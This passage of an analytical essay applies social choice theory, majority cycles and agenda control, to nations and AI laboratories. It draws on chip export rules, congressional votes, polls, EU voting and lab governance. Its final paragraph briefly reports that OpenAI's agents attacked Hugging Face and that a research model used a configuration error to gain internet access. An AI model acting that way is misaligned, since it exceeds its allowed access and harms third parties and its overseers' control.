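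Agenda control can thus make a group's policy stable and predictable, at least while its procedures last. But when majorities cycle, none of these mechanisms gives the group a ranking of its own. If the group's choices then follow a complete and transitive ranking, that ranking belongs to the person who controls the proposals.

If one official controls the agenda, someone who only wants to forecast a rival's behaviour can treat the state as a single player and use that official's payoffs. A president who controls chip exports, or a founder with most of a company's votes, depends even less on procedure. The polls that Roussel and colleagues cite as evidence of what states want would then matter only if they changed the official's mind or limited which proposals could pass.

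Agenda control makes it harder to argue that a race is in the nation's interest. A majority vote for racing may show only that the agenda setter wanted to race, and the voters who passed it may all have preferred the policy they gave up. A new setter could also reverse the nation's policy without any citizen or legislator changing their mind.

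## Evidence on nations

Governments often reverse their policies, but a reversal does not prove that a nation lacks coherent preferences. A majority cycle could cause it, and so could several more ordinary things. An observer usually sees the policies but not the preference rankings behind them.

### A test for a cycle

Suppose a nation replaces policy C with B, then B with A, and finally A with C. This shows a cycle only if the same deciders, with the same information, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An analyst therefore has to rule out three other explanations:

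- A new decider: an election, a reshuffle or a transfer of authority between departments puts people with different rankings in charge.
- New information: the deciders are the same, but they have learned something that changes how they rank the options.
- A bargain or outside pressure: a rival, an ally or a company has offered something for the change or threatened to punish its absence. "Sell the chips" and "sell the chips and receive rare earths in return" are different options, and a government can rank them differently without any inconsistency.

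A fixed group with fixed rankings cannot cycle between only two options. If a government permits a product, bans it and then permits it again, either somebody changed their mind or one of the three explanations applies.

A nation's steady policy is weak evidence of a coherent ranking, because a veto can hold the policy in place while majority preferences cycle. The best evidence would be the decision-makers' rankings of at least three options, recorded at the same time.

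### Opinion before the Gulf War

In the months before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders had to decide how to respond to Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. In *Intervention and Intransitivity*, Gaubatz (1995) asked whether the American public could have had circular preferences over the leaders' options.

No survey had asked people to rank those options, so Gaubatz worked from published research on how Americans think about foreign policy. Researchers in this field look for a few underlying dimensions, such as willingness to use force, that explain why people's answers to many survey questions are correlated. Gaubatz valued the political scientist Ronald Hinckley's 1988 account because Hinckley gave the percentage of the public in each position, suggested which demographic groups held each one, and argued that the pattern had been stable since the Second World War. If each position implies a ranking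 of the options, the percentages show which option would win each two-way vote.

Three invented groups of equal size show how this can produce a cycle:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventionists | War | Sanctions | Stay out |
| Cautious internationalists | Sanctions | Stay out | War |
| "Win or get out" | Stay out | War | Sanctions |

A majority prefers war to sanctions, another majority prefers sanctions to staying out, and a third majority prefers staying out to war. This cycle depends on a group that would rather stay out but, if the country must be involved, prefers a quick victory to a long siege. Its members resemble the officials who would sprint or halt an AI programme but dislike a slow one.

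Gaubatz concluded that there "may be important intransitivities" in the public's ranking of the options, and his evidence supports no stronger claim. He inferred the rankings from general attitudes, but two people with the same general attitudes may rank war and sanctions differently. Hinckley's percentages also described the public over several decades, while opinion was changing that winter. In Washington Post polls, support for war with Iraq rose from 55% on 18 December 1990 to 63% by 6 January 1991.

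In the January poll, support for the war fell to 44% if it would mean a thousand American casualties. This drop is consistent with coherent preferences, because someone can prefer a war with few casualties to no war, and no war to one with many. Respondents could not know which kind of war to expect, since the Defense Department's prewar estimates ran as high as 20,000 casualties.

The polls Gaubatz cites on Bosnia in 1993 are even further apart. Only 12% told ABC News that the United States should try to stop the fighting if the Europeans refused to help. A few weeks earlier, 94% had told another pollster that military force was at least somewhat preferable as a way to get food and relief supplies delivered in conflicts like Bosnia or Somalia. The two questions describe different missions, so the 82-point gap does not show that anyone's preferences were inconsistent.

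None of these polls measured how many people held the ranking that could cause a cycle, which in the example is staying out first, war second and sanctions last. As with the Dutch parties, if few people held that ranking, a cycle would have required two very narrow majorities. Gaubatz called for new kinds of polling because he thought that without them it would be difficult to make credible claims about public opinion's role in foreign policy.

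### Promises that outlast governments

If shifting majorities regularly changed nations' policies, democracies should be bad at keeping international promises, because their leaders change often and depend on public support. Military alliances are one way to check this. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states fulfil their alliance commitments about 75% of the time.

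The figure depends on what counts as a broken promise. In 1980 the political scientist Alan Sabrosky estimated that allies kept their promises only 27% of the time, largely because he counted whether they fought alongside each other, whatever their treaty required. Many treaties oblige a state only to stay neutral, or to help only against a particular enemy. When researchers compared each state's conduct with what it had promised, they found that most of the apparent betrayals had not broken the treaty.

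Alliances between democracies have lasted longer than alliances between non-democracies or between a democracy and a non-democracy. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied cases in which a new leader drew support from different domestic interests than the previous one. Such a change made non-democracies, but not democracies, more likely to abandon an alliance.

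This is partly because democracies are careful about what they promise. Alliances signed among democracies between 1815 and 2003 were more likely to require consultation instead of committing leaders in advance to fight, and their defence pacts were more likely to limit when a member had to join in. A government that expects its successors to disagree with it has a good reason to write treaties this way.

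This evidence counts against the idea that democracies are too changeable to make agreements with, but it concerns whether their policies are stable, not whether they have a group ranking. Once a government has signed a treaty, the treaty is the status quo, and some faction may be able to block a decision to leave it.

In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, the best choice depends on stability. On their scores, if a rival keeps its promise with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, and a rival as reliable as the average ally would be well above that threshold.

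But wartime allies can see whether their partner has sent troops, while a laboratory can train a system in secret. Reliability on average may also not reassure allies in the gravest case. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, notes that the NATO members most exposed to a Russian attack are also the most sceptical that the alliance would defend them, although democracies have the better record as allies.

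### American chip exports

The United States has changed its rules on selling advanced AI chips to China many times since 2022, and most of the changes can be dated from official documents. The chips matter because training and running the most capable AI systems takes a great deal of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues export licences.

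On 7 October 2022, under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which restricted exports of advanced chips, computers containing them, and some chipmaking equipment. BIS says the restrictions took effect in phases over two weeks. A year later the same administration widened them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement remains in force, according to the law firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

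On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI diffusion rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and would also have controlled some model weights, the numbers that encode a trained AI system. Companies were to comply from 15 May. On 13 May, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler instructed officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

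The Trump administration then reversed its own decisions. In April 2025 it required Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue from the sales. The administration had been negotiating with Beijing over rare-earth magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked the licences to those talks.

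Another reversal followed that autumn. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to their majority-owned affiliates. After Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce at the end of October, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the extension from 10 November.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more capable chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau had previously refused licences for such sales by default, and it now reviews them case by case. The seller must show that the sales will not delay chips for American customers, and may ship no more than half as many to China and Macau as to customers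 in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before export.

The newest change, by contrast, tightened controls. Chinese companies had been renting time on advanced chips in other countries' data centres, which BIS's earlier advice had left largely uncontrolled. On 15 November 2026, BIS announced an interim rule requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American buyers. It took effect on 19 November and formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

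| Date | Decision | Who held it | Direction | Likeliest explanation of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips | Biden administration | Tighter | |
| October 2023 | Wider controls | Biden administration | Tighter | |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | Biden administration | Tighter | |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for H20 | Trump administration | Tighter | |
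| May 2025 | Diffusion rule dropped | Trump administration | Looser | New decider |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed | Trump | Looser | Bargain with China, payment from Nvidia |
| November 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended | Trump administration | Looser | Bargain with China |
| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 sales allowed | Trump | Looser | Payment, lobbying |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Treasury and National Security Council | Tighter | New information, or a change of department |

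The diffusion rule is the clearest case, because the United States changed presidents between January and May 2025 while little about chips or China changed. The H20 decision involved one president and two options, so it cannot be a preference cycle by itself, and the offer he received in July was better than the one he had rejected in April.

### Who decided in November 2026

The latest change is the hardest to explain, because the same administration had scrapped worldwide licensing and then required licences for five more countries. The obvious explanation is new information. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had left the week before, after reports of a relationship with a woman whom the government is investigating for possibly helping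 to smuggle chips to China. Beijing has denied trying to spy on him. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that his departure heightened concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia.

Yet officials evidently knew about much of this well before they acted. According to the German agency report dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, the Commerce Department says that in the summer of 2025 it had already demanded Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing chips to China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had been urging Congress to pass a law on remote access.

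The rule's authorship did change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently complained that Lutnick's department was delaying tighter controls that the Treasury and the State Department wanted. Trump defended Lutnick, saying that he had not wanted to damage relations with China.

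UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, which summarises South China Morning Post reporting, reports Bessent's claim that the Treasury, State, Defense and the US trade representative's office had all wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. The list restricts what American firms may sell to a listed company. If Bessent is right, four agencies wanted to act and Commerce, which controls the list, did not. Majority rule among the five would have put Megaspeed on the list much earlier. The delay fits agenda control far better than a majority cycle, and a handover from Commerce to the Treasury and the National Security Council counts as a change of decider even though the president stayed the same.

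These reports show the departments' views on whether to list Megaspeed, but not how each department ranks, say, banning all sales, licensing older chips, and selling freely. Majority preferences among the departments could be circular over those three policies, and a president who tended to follow the majority of his advisers would then have circular preferences too. Nothing in the record shows that this happened.

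Some of the rules look inconsistent. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS can consider a Chinese company's application for H200s on its merits if the chips are going to China, but it still presumes refusal if they are going to the same company's subsidiary in Malaysia. An actor might choose these rules if it wanted to sell older chips under close supervision and stop unsupervised purchases elsewhere, but it would hardly do so if it simply wanted China to have less computing power. Trump expressed something like the first preference the day after BIS announced the remote access rule, saying of less advanced chips that "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing."

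This kind of explanation needs a limit, because an analyst who can add another detail to the options after every reversal can make any sequence of decisions look coherent, and the test would then detect nothing. An analyst may add bargains and payments, which public records show independently of the reversal they explain, but not a preference invented to fit the decisions.

Actual exports can also change without a government decision. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping its licensed H200-generation chips to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter, and Kress gave no reason for stopping. A Chinese analyst who inferred American preferences from the number of chips arriving would wrongly conclude that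 Washington had reversed its policy.

### State AI laws in Congress

The president and a few officials make most chip decisions, and they deliberate in secret. Congress records its votes, so a better place to look for a majority cycle is the dispute over pre-emption, meaning whether federal law should stop states from regulating AI.

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. The Senate tied the moratorium to federal funding, then removed it from the bill.

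| Date in 2025 | Chamber | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | House | Pass the bill with the moratorium | 215–214 |
| 1 July | Senate | Remove the moratorium | 99–1 |
| 1 July | Senate | Pass the bill without it | 51–50, with the vice president's vote |
| 3 July | House | Pass the bill without it | 218–214 |

Within six weeks, the House approved a bill with a moratorium in May and a version without one in July. Both times it was choosing between the bill on offer and no bill, so the votes do not show that it reversed itself. The three options were the bill with the moratorium, the bill without it, and no bill. In a cycle, each option would beat one of the others and lose to the other. In the House, no bill lost to both versions. In the Senate, the bill without the moratorium beat both the version with it and no bill, so it was the Condorcet winner. Neither chamber therefore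 had a cycle, whatever the result would have been for the one pair it did not compare.

This conclusion assumes that members' votes matched their preferences and that the House's preferences held steady from May to July. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said after the May vote that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have opposed it. The bill passed by one vote, so hers was enough to change the result. Ted Cruz, who had been the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and its defeat was certain. The 99–1 result therefore overstates how many senators opposed pre-emption.

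A vote on a tax bill is also very weak evidence of what members want on AI. Members who would have rejected the moratorium on its own accepted it in May to get the tax provisions. An agenda setter can bundle issues in this way to pass something that a majority dislikes. The two chambers' votes give no reliable ranking of pre-emption against other ways of regulating AI, such as federal standards that leave the states free to go further.

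Supporters tried again in late 2025 to attach pre-emption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft federal legislation. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The White House and Congress were by then pursuing different policies. They make decisions separately, with separate powers, and each had been fairly consistent, although an outsider could describe the result as a nation contradicting itself.

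### What polls about the race can show

Pollsters regularly find that Americans want their country to be ahead in AI and also want AI development to be slower or under stricter rules. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Roughly four in five also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The same year, the Pew Research Center found that 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

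These majorities do not contradict each other. If 80% of people hold one opinion and 79% hold another, at least 59% hold both, and most of them probably want the country to lead while following rules. The survey did not ask what they would give up if they could not have both, so their answers do not show how they would rank the policies.

Suppose the choice is among regulated development, an unregulated race and a halt. A poll finds that 80% prefer regulated development to the race, and another finds that 60% prefer the race to a halt. Both of these invented populations would give those answers:

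| Ranking | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated development, race, halt | 40% | 40% |
| Regulated development, halt, race | 40% | 0% |
| Halt, regulated development, race | 0% | 40% |
| Race, regulated development, halt | 20% | 0% |
| Race, halt, regulated development | 0% | 20% |

In the first population, everyone prefers regulated development to a halt, and the majority has a coherent ranking. In the second, 60% prefer a halt to regulated development, so majority preferences form a cycle. Both populations would produce the same results in the two polls.

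Larger majorities can rule out a cycle. If p% of people prefer A to B and q% prefer B to C, at least (p + q − 100)% hold both views, and each of them must prefer A to C. If p + q is more than 150, this group is a majority, so no cycle is possible. Since 80% prefer regulated development to the race, a majority of more than 70% for the race over a halt would rule out a cycle without a poll comparing regulated development with a halt.

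The Gallup figures would pass this threshold if "it is important to be ahead" meant "an unregulated race is better than a halt", but it probably doesn't. Someone may want the United States to lead and still prefer that everyone stop if the only alternative is a race without rules. The poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, suggests that many people would. But that poll concerns a particular kind of system and a halt in every country, so it cannot replace the missing comparison either.

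Pollsters could fill the gap by asking the same respondents to rank three policies, to choose between each pair, or to rate each policy from 0 to 10, as in the election surveys that Barbaro and Kurella used. Any of these would give the share of people with each of the six possible rankings, so an analyst could check directly for a cycle. Asking for a ranking prevents respondents from giving circular answers, while separate pairwise questions would show how many individuals are inconsistent.

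The policies also need to be worded the same way for every respondent. "Slow down" may mean a national law to one respondent and a treaty with China to another, and the Bosnian polls show how much such details matter. The deliberative polls that List and colleagues studied collected rankings, so the method is well established. Polls on AI have mostly asked people whether they agree with a single statement or had them choose one answer from a list, and first choices alone are not enough to detect a cycle.

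### How China and the European Union decide

The American cases contain no demonstrated cycle, but the United States has a strong presidency and publishes much of what its government does. In China, the Communist Party's top leadership sets national technology policy, ministries and regulators carry it out, and outsiders do not see votes or minutes. If Xi Jinping decides alone, only his ranking matters and majority cycles cannot arise. If he chooses among proposals that ministries have bargained over, the shortlist may reflect several rankings. Foreign observers can seldom tell which is closer to the truth.

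Chinese chip policy also appears contradictory. Beijing objects to American export controls, and The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Chinese officials warned Washington in November 2026 that further limits would disrupt global supply chains. But when the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

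A government could reasonably want its companies to be free to buy American chips and also want them to buy Chinese ones. The companies may rank these aims differently. Martin Lau, the president of the technology company Tencent, said that the American rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China". The public record doesn't show any Chinese body comparing three options with one another, so it doesn't support the claim that China's preferences are cyclic or the unified ranking that race models give China.

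The European Union has published rules for combining the views of its 27 member governments. For most legislation, including the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, must both approve it. The Council needs a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

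A qualified majority is too weak to exclude cycles. Each one may leave out up to 35% of the population and up to 12 states, so three of them can between them leave out everybody. For example, the member states can be divided into these blocs, each with about a third of the population:

- Germany, Spain, Ireland, Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia, Latvia, Estonia, Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta.
- France, Italy, Hungary, Austria and Bulgaria.
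- Poland, Romania, the Netherlands and the other eight.

Any two of these blocs form a qualified majority. If they ranked three AI policies as the hawks, market advocates and safety advocates do, the Council's preferences would cycle. The Council's voting rule has a Nakamura number of 3, as does simple majority rule with an odd number of members.

The rest of the procedure makes repeated reversals unlikely in practice. Normally only the Commission can propose a law, so governments cannot keep replacing one policy with another without its cooperation. During the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most general AI models, yet in February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 states endorsed the final text. Their unanimity shows that every government preferred the text to having no law, or at least did not want to be seen opposing it, but not how they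 ranked the discarded versions.

On foreign and security policy, the Council usually needs unanimity. This rules out cycles but lets one government block a common position. If the EU treated an agreement to pause AI development as security policy, it could therefore have no preference between joining and staying out, even if 26 of its 27 governments wanted to join.

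## Evidence on laboratories

A laboratory's decision rules are often easier to learn than a government's, because a company that sells shares to the American public must disclose how voting power is divided. Among five leading American laboratories, control ranges from a single owner to several bodies with separate powers.

### Owners who cannot lose a vote

Elon Musk's laboratory, xAI, now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. In May 2026, before SpaceX sold shares to the public, he held 85.1% of its voting power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which fund overseers put his voting power after the sale at 79%, although he would own only 42% of the equity. Only a class of shares that he controls can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for the share sale, discloses that he can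 also elect the entire board.

Mark Zuckerberg controls more than 61% of the votes at Meta, according to a shareholder proposal for one vote per share reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. At the 2026 annual meeting, the proposal on Meta's share structure failed with 26.5% of the vote, according to the newsletter post *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes were in favour.

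On any question put to shareholders, Musk at xAI and Zuckerberg at Meta each meet Arrow's definition of a dictator, so each man's ranking of the options is also his company's. A modeller can fairly give either company a single set of payoffs, though these are one man's and may differ from those of the staff or the other investors.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is a less certain case. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes, so they win every vote when they agree, but neither has a majority alone. If they disagreed and the other shareholders voted as a bloc, any two of the three could outvote the third, just as any two of the hawks, market advocates and safety advocates can. Treating Alphabet as one player is reasonable as long as the two founders want the same things.

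### When the boss cannot watch everything

Owners influence decisions, such as how long to test a model, through executives and research teams rather than by shareholder vote, and overruling those people takes time and attention. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) shows that this burden is enough to make an organisation's choices circular, even with a clear chain of command. The paper models a government agency, but the same reasoning applies to a laboratory.

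In Jo's model, a subordinate makes an initial choice, and the boss either accepts it or takes a loss to change it. Suppose a research team wants to release an AI model immediately, while the chief executive wants four months of testing first. Each loses one unit of payoff for every month the delay differs from their ideal, and the chief executive loses another three units by overruling the team.

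- Between no delay and two months, the team picks no delay. The chief executive would gain only two units by changing this, so it stands.
- Between two months and four, the team picks two. The chief executive would again gain only two units, so this stands too.
- Between no delay and four months, the chief executive would gain four units by overruling the team, so the laboratory delays for four months.

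The laboratory therefore chooses no delay over a two-month delay, a two-month delay over a four-month delay, and a four-month delay over no delay. No utility function fits these choices, although both people have coherent rankings.

Its behaviour is still predictable. If the team can propose any delay, it will propose one month, the shortest delay that the chief executive won't bother to change.

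| Chief executive's ideal delay, in months | Resulting delay, in months |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 |

Replacing a chief executive who wants one month with one who wants three would change nothing. An outsider who predicted the laboratory's conduct from the chief executive's public statements would be wrong in every row.

Jo notes that incomplete control often makes an organisation's choices intransitive, and credits the observation to *Managerial Dilemmas*, a 1992 book by Gary Miller (not the Nicholas Miller who proposed the uncovered set). The book applies a theorem that Sen proved in 1970. If two people or groups each have the final say over at least one pair of options, and the organisation respects unanimous preferences, some set of rankings will produce a cycle.

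A laboratory could meet these conditions by letting two research teams each decide whether to send their own experiments through a security review. A review slows the team that undergoes it, but an unreviewed experiment endangers both. Each team would most like to skip review while the other team undergoes it.

| Outcome | Team 1's ranking | Team 2's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both review | Second | Second |
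| Only team 2 reviews | First | Fourth |
| Only team 1 reviews | Fourth | First |
| Neither reviews | Third | Third |

At first, both teams review. Team 1 has the final say over its own review and skips it, so the laboratory moves to "only team 2 reviews". Team 2 then skips its review too, which leaves neither team reviewing. Both teams prefer the original outcome to this one, so a laboratory that respects unanimous preferences must rank the original higher, which completes the cycle.

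In practice the laboratory would probably remain without reviews, since neither team gains by reviewing alone. A manager could take the decision away from the teams and require reviews, but would then have to check every experiment. Miller thought that managers also had to persuade subordinates to cooperate, which in Sen's terms means changing the subordinates' rankings until the cycle disappears.

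### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

When OpenAI completed its restructuring, its chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation remained in control of the company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI said that Microsoft then held about 27% of the company and that current and former employees and investors held 47%, which leaves about 26% for the Foundation. Neowin reported that the Foundation controls the company through its right to appoint all the directors and replace them at any time.

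In October 2025, all nine directors of the OpenAI Foundation were also to sit on the company's board. Separate boards could in principle pull the company in different directions, but boards with the same members and the same voting rule have the same majority preference. The two boards remain closely linked, and two directors announced since then, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both. The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board but only observes the company's, without a vote.

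Christiano also joined the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation says the committee's remit covers all of OpenAI. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee can require safety measures and halt a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had used its authority to delay releases.

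Management proposes releases and the committee can veto them, so a release needs the approval of both, much as the state AI programme needed the approval of both the minister and the median legislator. If management wants to release a model now and the committee wants to wait, OpenAI waits, but that doesn't show that OpenAI as a whole prefers waiting. The company's directors must consider only its mission when they make safety and security decisions. This narrows what they can argue for, but they can still disagree about whether releasing a model serves the mission.

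### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before the sale, a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the board. Anthropic describes the trustees as insulated from any financial interest in Anthropic.

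The founders' company is a small committee in which each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the 50.1%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, can't decide alone. A majority of the seven normally decides. Without one, the founders' votes generally follow the split among holders of ordinary voting shares, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

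The founders' majority preferences can be circular even though a decision requires four of their seven votes. If three founders ranked three policies as the hawks do, two as the market advocates do and two as the safety advocates do, any two of these blocs would have at least four votes, and the majority preferences would form a cycle. The founders have worked together since 2021, which probably makes such a split less likely.

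The trust's influence depends on which seats it has filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post written before the listing by the pseudonymous loops (2026), describes a board with seven seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, and preferred shareholders had elected one director. The trust was entitled to four seats but had filled three. If its three directors had all opposed the other three, Dario Amodei would have broken the tie in favor of his own side. If the trust had filled its fourth seat with someone who agreed with its other directors, they would have won by four votes to three, reversing the decision without any sitting director changing their mind.

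The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special share disappears, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This would slow any later change in who controls the company's decisions.

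Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Arrow's theorem would apply even to a single director who ranked policies separately by each interest and then combined the three rankings, with the interests in place of voters. The director could avoid this by comparing the sizes of the gains and losses, but would then have to judge how much each interest counts, because neither the duty to balance nor Harsanyi's theorem sets the weights.

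### Do shareholders cycle?

The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1983 that shareholders in ordinary companies can decide consistently because they want much the same thing, a higher return. On this view, shareholders' rankings are alike or at least single-peaked, and giving votes to employees or creditors as well would invite inconsistent decisions.

Jeffrey Gordon was less confident, arguing in 1991 that shareholders with the power to propose business decisions could fall into cycles, and that this helps to justify the usual legal rule leaving such decisions to the board. The rule prevents these cycles by limiting who can make proposals, just as committee jurisdictions keep a legislature at a structure-induced equilibrium. But the board also votes by majority, so the same problem can arise there.

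Easterbrook and Fischel's argument suits a company with one measurable goal better than it suits OpenAI and Anthropic, because both give power to people chosen to care about something besides returns. Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the trust, the founders' company and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

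### OpenAI's board in November 2023

At first sight, the best-known dispute inside a laboratory looks like a cycle in the board's preferences. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and appointed Mira Murati in his place. Within three days it had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, and two days later it agreed to bring Altman back.

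The timing of Altman's dismissal depended more on a change in the board's membership than on a change in any director's preferences. Three directors had left earlier that year, which cut the board from nine to six and gave the four directors who wanted Altman out a majority. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, later testified that he had been considering the move for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

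Sam Altman returned to OpenAI because more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. His change of mind alone did not force the outcome, since the other three directors who had voted for the dismissal still outnumbered him on the remaining board.

The directors' situation had changed, though. On 17 November they could reasonably hope to remove Altman and keep the company. By 21 November they had learned that they would probably have to choose between Altman and most of the staff. Someone can consistently rank removing Altman and keeping the staff first, keeping both second, and losing both last. New information and outside pressure could explain the reversal, and the agreement also installed a largely new board.

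There is no public evidence of how each director ranked Altman, Murati and Shear at any one time, so a cycle remains possible. It is less likely, because the employees' threat is enough to explain Altman's return.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

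Anthropic has moved once between two options, pausing regardless of what rivals do and pausing only if it has a lead. A single move between two options can't demonstrate a cycle. The change could have come from new information, a shift of influence inside the company, or leaders abandoning a commitment when it became hard to keep.

New information is enough to explain why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a player does better by holding back only if the rival is likely enough to do the same. If Anthropic's leaders ranked the outcomes that way throughout, they could have promised to pause when they thought other laboratories might follow, then withdrawn the promise when they lost that hope. The company's later position matches this account. As Mowshowitz reads the October filing, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who monitor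 its work from within, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

The change also fits a less flattering explanation, that leaders always ranked staying competitive above pausing. A promise to pause is easy to keep while a company's models are far from dangerous and hard to keep once they come close. Leaders with that ranking could have made the promise for the sake of their reputation and dropped it before they had to act on it. The ranking is also coherent, but it would mean that governments and rivals should never have relied on the pledge.

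There is little sign that the decision-makers changed. All seven founders are still at Anthropic and eligible to vote through their company. Influence may have shifted among them, or among the staff who drafted the policy, in ways outsiders would not see. New information seems the simplest explanation, though nobody outside has seen the estimates that would confirm it.

### OpenAI stops, restarts and shelves a release

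After its AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

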